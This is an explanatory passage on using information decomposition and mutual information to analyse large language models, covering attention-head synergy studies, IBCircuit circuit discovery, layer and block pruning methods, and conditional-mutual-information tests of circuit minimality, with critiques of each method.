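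A full partial information decomposition (PID) becomes impractical much sooner. It has 4 terms for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and 7,828,352 for six. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, call it intractable for six or more variables.

Several methods reduce the computation needed, and most studies combine two or three of them. The examples in the table are for GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

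| Shortcut | Effect on the cost | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Larger units, such as attention heads | 144 heads instead of millions of connections | Differences between the connections inside a unit |
| Pairs only | 10,296 pairs of heads | Redundancy and synergy that involve three or more heads |
| A random sample of small groups | As many groups as the researcher can afford | Results for groups outside the sample |
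| O-information | One number per group | Separate amounts of redundancy and synergy |
| Gaussian approximation | Needs only variances and correlations | Nonlinear dependence |
| Learned noise | One training run scores all units | A measure of each unit's unique information |

Looking only at pairs can miss everything, as in the earlier example of the parity of three bits.

### Attention heads and the computational graph

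Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer, or block, contains several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is an ordinary network with one hidden layer. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one:

1. Multiply the current token's numbers by a weight matrix to get a query. Multiply the numbers of the current and all earlier tokens by two other matrices to get a key and a value for each.
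2. Compare the query with every key. The better the match, the larger the share that token receives. The shares add up to 1.
3. Average the values according to these shares, multiply the result by a fourth matrix, and add it to the current token's residual stream.

The shares change with every text, so they are activations, not weights. Only the four matrices contain connections in the sense used so far.

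All heads and MLPs add their output to the same residual stream, so each can directly influence every later one. In the computational graph, heads and MLPs are nodes and these possible influences are edges. If a head's query, key and value inputs count separately, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers of 25 heads, has 2,235,025. A circuit is a part of this graph that can perform a particular task by itself.

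An edge is much coarser than a connection. Each head in these two models outputs 64 numbers, which the query input of a later head maps to another 64. An edge between two heads therefore combines 64 × 64 = 4,096 weighted links.

### A synergistic core in the middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, used pairs of heads to study models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. In a fourth model, DeepSeek V2 Lite Chat, the units were experts, which are sub-networks that the model switches on only for some tokens. The procedure has five steps:

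1. Give the model a prompt from one of six categories, which range from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue, and let it generate 100 tokens.
2. At each token, record the length of every head's output vector. This reduces each head to a series of 100 numbers.
3. For each pair of heads, decompose the information that their present values give about their next values.
4. Average the results over time and prompts, and then over all pairs that include a given head.
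5. Rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract one rank from the other.

The third step uses integrated information decomposition (ΦID), which extends PID to two targets. It splits the quantity

I(X1 now, X2 now; X1 next, X2 next)

The information in two heads can be redundant, unique to the first, unique to the second, or synergistic. It can fall into any of these four categories at the current token and any of the four at the next, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 parts. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use only the part that is synergistic at both times and the part that is redundant at both times.

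Synergy dominated in the middle layers, and redundancy in the early and late ones. In Pythia-1B, a model with published snapshots from its training, this pattern was absent at first and appeared gradually. The researchers compare this pattern to the human brain, where earlier work found more redundancy in sensory and motor regions and more synergy in regions linked to complex thought.

#### Interventions

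The researchers then switched off heads, starting with the most synergistic. This changed the model's next-token predictions more than switching off heads in random order did, averaged over five such orders. In another test, they added noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic heads, less when it was in random heads, and least when it was in the most redundant heads.

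They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further on mathematics, updating only half of its heads, with five runs for each choice of heads. With reinforcement learning, updating the synergistic half gave the best results, about 1.4 standard deviations better than updating a random half and 5.0 better than updating the redundant half. With supervised training on worked solutions, there was no significant difference.

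These interventions show that the ranking picks out important heads, but not that synergy makes them important. Most of the highly synergistic heads are in the middle layers, so removing them mainly damages those layers. A fairer control would remove random heads, matching the number of synergistic heads removed from each layer, but Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not describe one. They acknowledge that vector length is a crude summary of a head's output. For example, one head's vector for "cat" could be as long as another's for "dog".

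#### Independent heads can look synergistic

A more basic problem is that redundancy, as the study defines it, does not depend on whether the two sources supply the same information. This is true whether the study used minimum mutual information (MMI), as Riedl and Rosas report, or I_min, as its own methods section states. MMI sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two sources' mutual information with the target.

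Suppose two heads are independent, and each carries 1 bit about its own next value and nothing about the other's. All the information is then unique. But each head carries 1 bit about the pair's joint future, so MMI counts 1 bit as redundant. Solving the equations for all sixteen parts gives 2 bits for the part that is synergistic at both times, zero for the part that is redundant at both times, and −1 bit for each of four other parts.

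Heads that vary independently of each other, but are each predictable from their own past, would rank as highly synergistic. Removing them should also do more damage than removing heads that duplicate each other, and it did in the experiments. The "synergistic core" may therefore partly be a region where heads carry unique information.

One could test this by shifting each head's series by a different random amount, which preserves how well each head predicts itself but breaks any relation between heads. Any synergy that remains after the shift can't come from interaction between heads. The study's main text reports no such test.

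### Synergy as a criterion for emergence

Riedl and Rosas want researchers to use information decomposition whenever they claim that an AI system shows emergence, meaning that the whole does more than its parts. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. This kind of emergence differs from the "emergent abilities" that seem to appear suddenly as models grow, which can result from how a benchmark is scored.

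They cite the synergistic core as an example but note that it covers only synergy between pairs. Rosas is an author of both papers, so the citation isn't independent support.

A common criterion would make claims of emergence easier to compare, but the result can depend on the definition of redundancy. For the four-state target, the synergy is 1 bit under MMI and zero under the definition by Bertschinger and colleagues. Riedl and Rosas accept that no definition is best for all purposes and advise choosing one to suit the problem, so two researchers could choose different definitions and reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

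One of the tests they describe avoids this difficulty because it needs only ordinary mutual information. Let V be a property of the whole system, calculated from its parts X1 to Xn:

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xk now; V next)

If V is the parity of two bits and stays the same while the bits change at random, Ψ is +1 bit. If V is the complete state of two independent bits that never change, Ψ is 2 − 2 = 0, correctly indicating no emergence. If V is the value of three identical bits that never change, Ψ is 1 − 3 = −2 bits. Redundancy can therefore hide synergy, but a positive value is good evidence of synergy.

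*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) applies PID to units even larger than heads. It treats each paragraph of a model's written reasoning as a unit and the final answer as the target, so it analyzes the model's text rather than its network. It combines all earlier paragraphs into one source, so there are never more than two sources. A paragraph counts as repetitive if its redundant information exceeds both its unique and its synergistic information by a chosen factor. This test identified redundant steps over 10 percentage points more accurately than the methods it was compared with.

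### IBCircuit

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, use learned noise to find circuits. They give each attention head a gate λ between 0 and 1 and replace its output h with

ĥ = λ·h + (1 − λ)·ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as h. At λ = 1 the output is unchanged, and at λ = 0 it is pure noise. The model's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only the gates, all at the same time, to minimise

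−I(Y;C) + β·I(G;C)

Y is the original model's output, G its activations and C the noisy version. The first term favours gates that preserve the output, and the second penalises the information they let through. Both terms are too hard to compute, so the method replaces them with bounds. The first becomes the divergence between the original and noisy models' outputs, and the second becomes the divergence between the noisy circuit's distribution and a Gaussian.

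A gate limits how much information each number in a head's output can pass on. For a given λ, the limit is

½ log2[1 + λ²/(1 − λ)²]

The information about the head's own activation is 0.009 bits at λ = 0.1, 0.5 bits at λ = 0.5 and 3.18 bits at λ = 0.9. These values don't measure information about the task. An open gate means that task performance drops if noise replaces the head's output while the other gates stay as they are.

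If two heads carry the same information, training the gates together can close one gate and leave the other open, whereas CMI gives both heads a score of zero. The head with the closed gate still carries the information, so an open gate doesn't prove that a head's information is unique.

#### Nodes, edges and results

The method has two versions. One scores nodes, which are attention heads, and the other has a separate gate for each edge between heads, MLPs and the initial token representations. Neither scores connections between single neurons.

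Bian and colleagues tested both measures on GPT-2 small with two standard tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In Greater-Than, it has to complete the end year of a war that lasted from 1741 to 17__ with a number above 41.

The IBCircuit paper compares its method with several existing ones. ACDC removes edges one at a time and checks the output. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all removals at once, and edge attribution patching (EAP) is its version for edges. Subnetwork probing learns which nodes to keep. Circuits of attention heads were tested by replacing the activations of all other heads with activations from altered prompts, without retraining.

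| Test | IOI | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering the nodes of a circuit known from earlier work | IBCircuit best | ACDC better |
| Performance of circuits made of heads | IBCircuit better with few heads, others better above 90 | Similar to ACDC above 70 heads, worse with few |
| Performance of circuits made of edges | Better than ACDC and EAP | Better than ACDC and EAP |

The GPT-2 XL experiments covered only IOI. IBCircuit preserved the model's preference for the right name better than EAP did when both kept 30,000 to 70,000 edges, or 1.3% to 3.1% of the total.

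The information penalty explains only part of this success. On IOI, removing the penalty slightly worsened recovery of the known circuit, while removing the term that preserves the output made recovery much worse. The penalty mattered more on Greater-Than. Replacing it with the penalty from subnetwork probing, which counts how many gates are likely to be open, clearly worsened all circuits with 20 or more heads.

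### Removing whole blocks

*MI-PRUN* works with even larger units, whole transformer blocks. Zhang and colleagues measure the mutual information between a block's input and output and treat blocks with a high value as superfluous, reasoning that their output mostly repeats their input. But mutual information doesn't change under invertible transformations, so a block could completely rearrange its input and still get the highest possible value. The paper's main text doesn't name the estimator, so it's hard to tell what the scores capture.

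Several blocks that each seem unimportant may matter together, so the method also scores runs of neighbouring blocks. Llama2-7B has 32 blocks, so it has 528 possible runs. To save time, the search starts with the blocks that score as least important, tries nearby runs of the same length, and stops when the selection no longer changes. For the removal of five blocks from this model, the search started with blocks 23, 24, 26, 27 and 28 and ended with blocks 24 to 28.

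The table shows average accuracy on ten language tests. ShortGPT is a simpler method that ranks blocks by the cosine similarity between each block's input and output.

| Model | Parameters removed | Original | MI-PRUN | ShortGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 15.32% | 65.91% | 63.15% | 51.67% |
| Llama2-13B | 24.37% | 70.62% | 62.74% | 57.11% |
| Qwen-7B | 13.11% | 74.51% | 65.36% | 65.13% |
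| Qwen-14B | 15.58% | 76.93% | 73.64% | 66.06% |

Almost nine-tenths of the large lead on Llama2-7B comes from four of the ten tests, so the lead is less impressive than it looks. On one of these tests, WSC, which asks what a pronoun refers to, the two pruned models score 63.46% and 36.54%. These scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one model always answered yes and the other always answered no. Zhang and colleagues compare their search with a greedy one, but they do not report using the same search with cosine similarity, so we can't tell how much mutual information contributes.

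#### When removing layers improves accuracy

In *TAPIOCA*, Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) investigated why removing layers sometimes makes a model more accurate. They used TALE, which repeatedly removes the layer whose absence most improves accuracy on a validation set, without retraining the model. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, no removal improved its 87.5% accuracy on problems like those in its training data. On less familiar questions from the MMLU benchmark, removing layers raised its accuracy from 36.7% to 44.1%.

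Sharma and colleagues tested whether mutual information explains such gains by training a classifier on each layer's activations and using it to estimate the mutual information between the activations and the correct answer. The estimate dropped markedly at some layers, and removing the layers that TALE selected increased it at the next layer. But TALE also removed layers that had increased the information. They conclude that mutual information does not explain the gains.

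This test was reported without figures, and a classifier measures only the information it can extract. The exact information that all of a layer's activations hold about the answer cannot increase from one layer to the next, so an increase in the estimate must mean that the information became easier to extract or moved to the activations that the classifier used. The result is therefore evidence against using this estimate to choose which layers to remove. It doesn't test *MI-PRUN*, which compares a block's output with its input instead of with the answer.

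Sharma and colleagues think that some layers distort the activations for unfamiliar inputs, changing the distances between them, and that later layers cannot handle the distorted activations. As evidence, they gradually scaled down the contribution of one of the selected layers, and MMLU accuracy rose from 36.7% with the full contribution to 38.9% with none.

If they are right, no form of mutual information or CMI could have revealed the problem. These measures are never negative, because an ideal observer can ignore an unhelpful signal. A layer can supply information and still do harm because a trained network can't ignore such a signal.

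### CMI as a test of circuit minimality

A circuit is minimal if it contains no superfluous parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines this as having no redundant edges and turns it into a statistical hypothesis. Mechanistic Validity's *C02 — Conditional Mutual Information*, from a website on testing claims about circuits, proposes CMI instead. For each head in the circuit, one would compute

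I(head i; task output | all other heads in the circuit)

The circuit would pass the test if every head scored clearly above zero.

The proposal does not seem to have been carried out yet. The page gives a command for running a script but no measured values, and two related Mechanistic Validity pages, *A08 — Partial Information Decomposition* and *C04 — Partial Information Decomposition*, give no measured values either. The project uses removal tests for similar questions. Its page *D — How to Choose an Instrument* recommends removing one head at a time to test minimality, and its *Case Study* on the IOI circuit judges whether heads are necessary by the effect of ablation.

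The script also does not match the proposed test, which requires conditioning on all other heads at once. The pages on decomposition describe the script as working on pairs of heads. They are also inconsistent about the estimator. One describes sorting activations into bins, while the other describes a nearest-neighbour method.

Estimating conditional mutual information (CMI) with bins would give very misleading results at the example settings. These use eight bins and 40 prompts, so conditioning on one other head leaves five prompts per group. If the output is also sorted into eight bins, a head unrelated to the output would get an average CMI of about 1.6 bits, out of a maximum of 3. Conditioning on 19 other heads would create 8^19 groups, or about 10^17.

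Even exact values would not show whether a circuit is minimal, because duplicate heads would both score zero. A head can also have zero CMI and a strong effect. This happens, for example, when another head carries the same information but later parts of the network do not use the other head, as in the earlier receiver with weights of 1 and 0. Mechanistic Validity calls this combination paradoxical and suggests that it points to backup circuits, but they are only one possible explanation.

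### Bounding the CMI of single connections

None of these methods scores individual connections. IBCircuit comes closest, but each of its edges between attention heads still combines thousands of connections.

For the weight matrices in an MLP, a bound on CMI needs much less computation than an estimate. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with variance v to the receiver's weighted sum. For a sender Xj with weight w,

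I(Y;Xj | all other senders) ≤ ½ log2[1 + w²·uj/v]

where uj is the part of the sender's variance that linear regression on all the other senders cannot predict. This generalises the earlier formula for two senders, with uj in place of 1 − r². It is exact for Gaussian activations if Y is the noisy sum itself.

The Gaussian approximation can't be too low here, although in general it can err in either direction. Among signals with the same variance, a Gaussian signal carries the most information through Gaussian noise. A better, nonlinear prediction from the other senders would only reduce the remaining variance. An activation function applied after the noise can't add information.

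The value of uj depends only on the sender, so a layer with 4,096 senders needs 4,096 values. Inverting the senders' covariance matrix gives all of them at once, and the bounds for all 16.8 million connections then follow from these values and the weights. Every token provides a sample, so a million samples are easy to record, although neighbouring tokens are not independent.

For example, suppose a sender has variance 1, the other senders can predict 99% of that variance, the connection's weight is 0.1, and the noise variance is 0.1. The CMI of this connection is then at most 0.0007 bits. A high bound doesn't show that the CMI is high, because the other senders may contain the same information in a nonlinear form. As with CMI itself, one has to recompute the bounds after removing each connection.

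At a fixed noise level, the bound ranks a receiver's connections by w²·uj. This quantity is also the average squared error left in the receiver's weighted sum after removing the connection and refitting the other weights and the bias.
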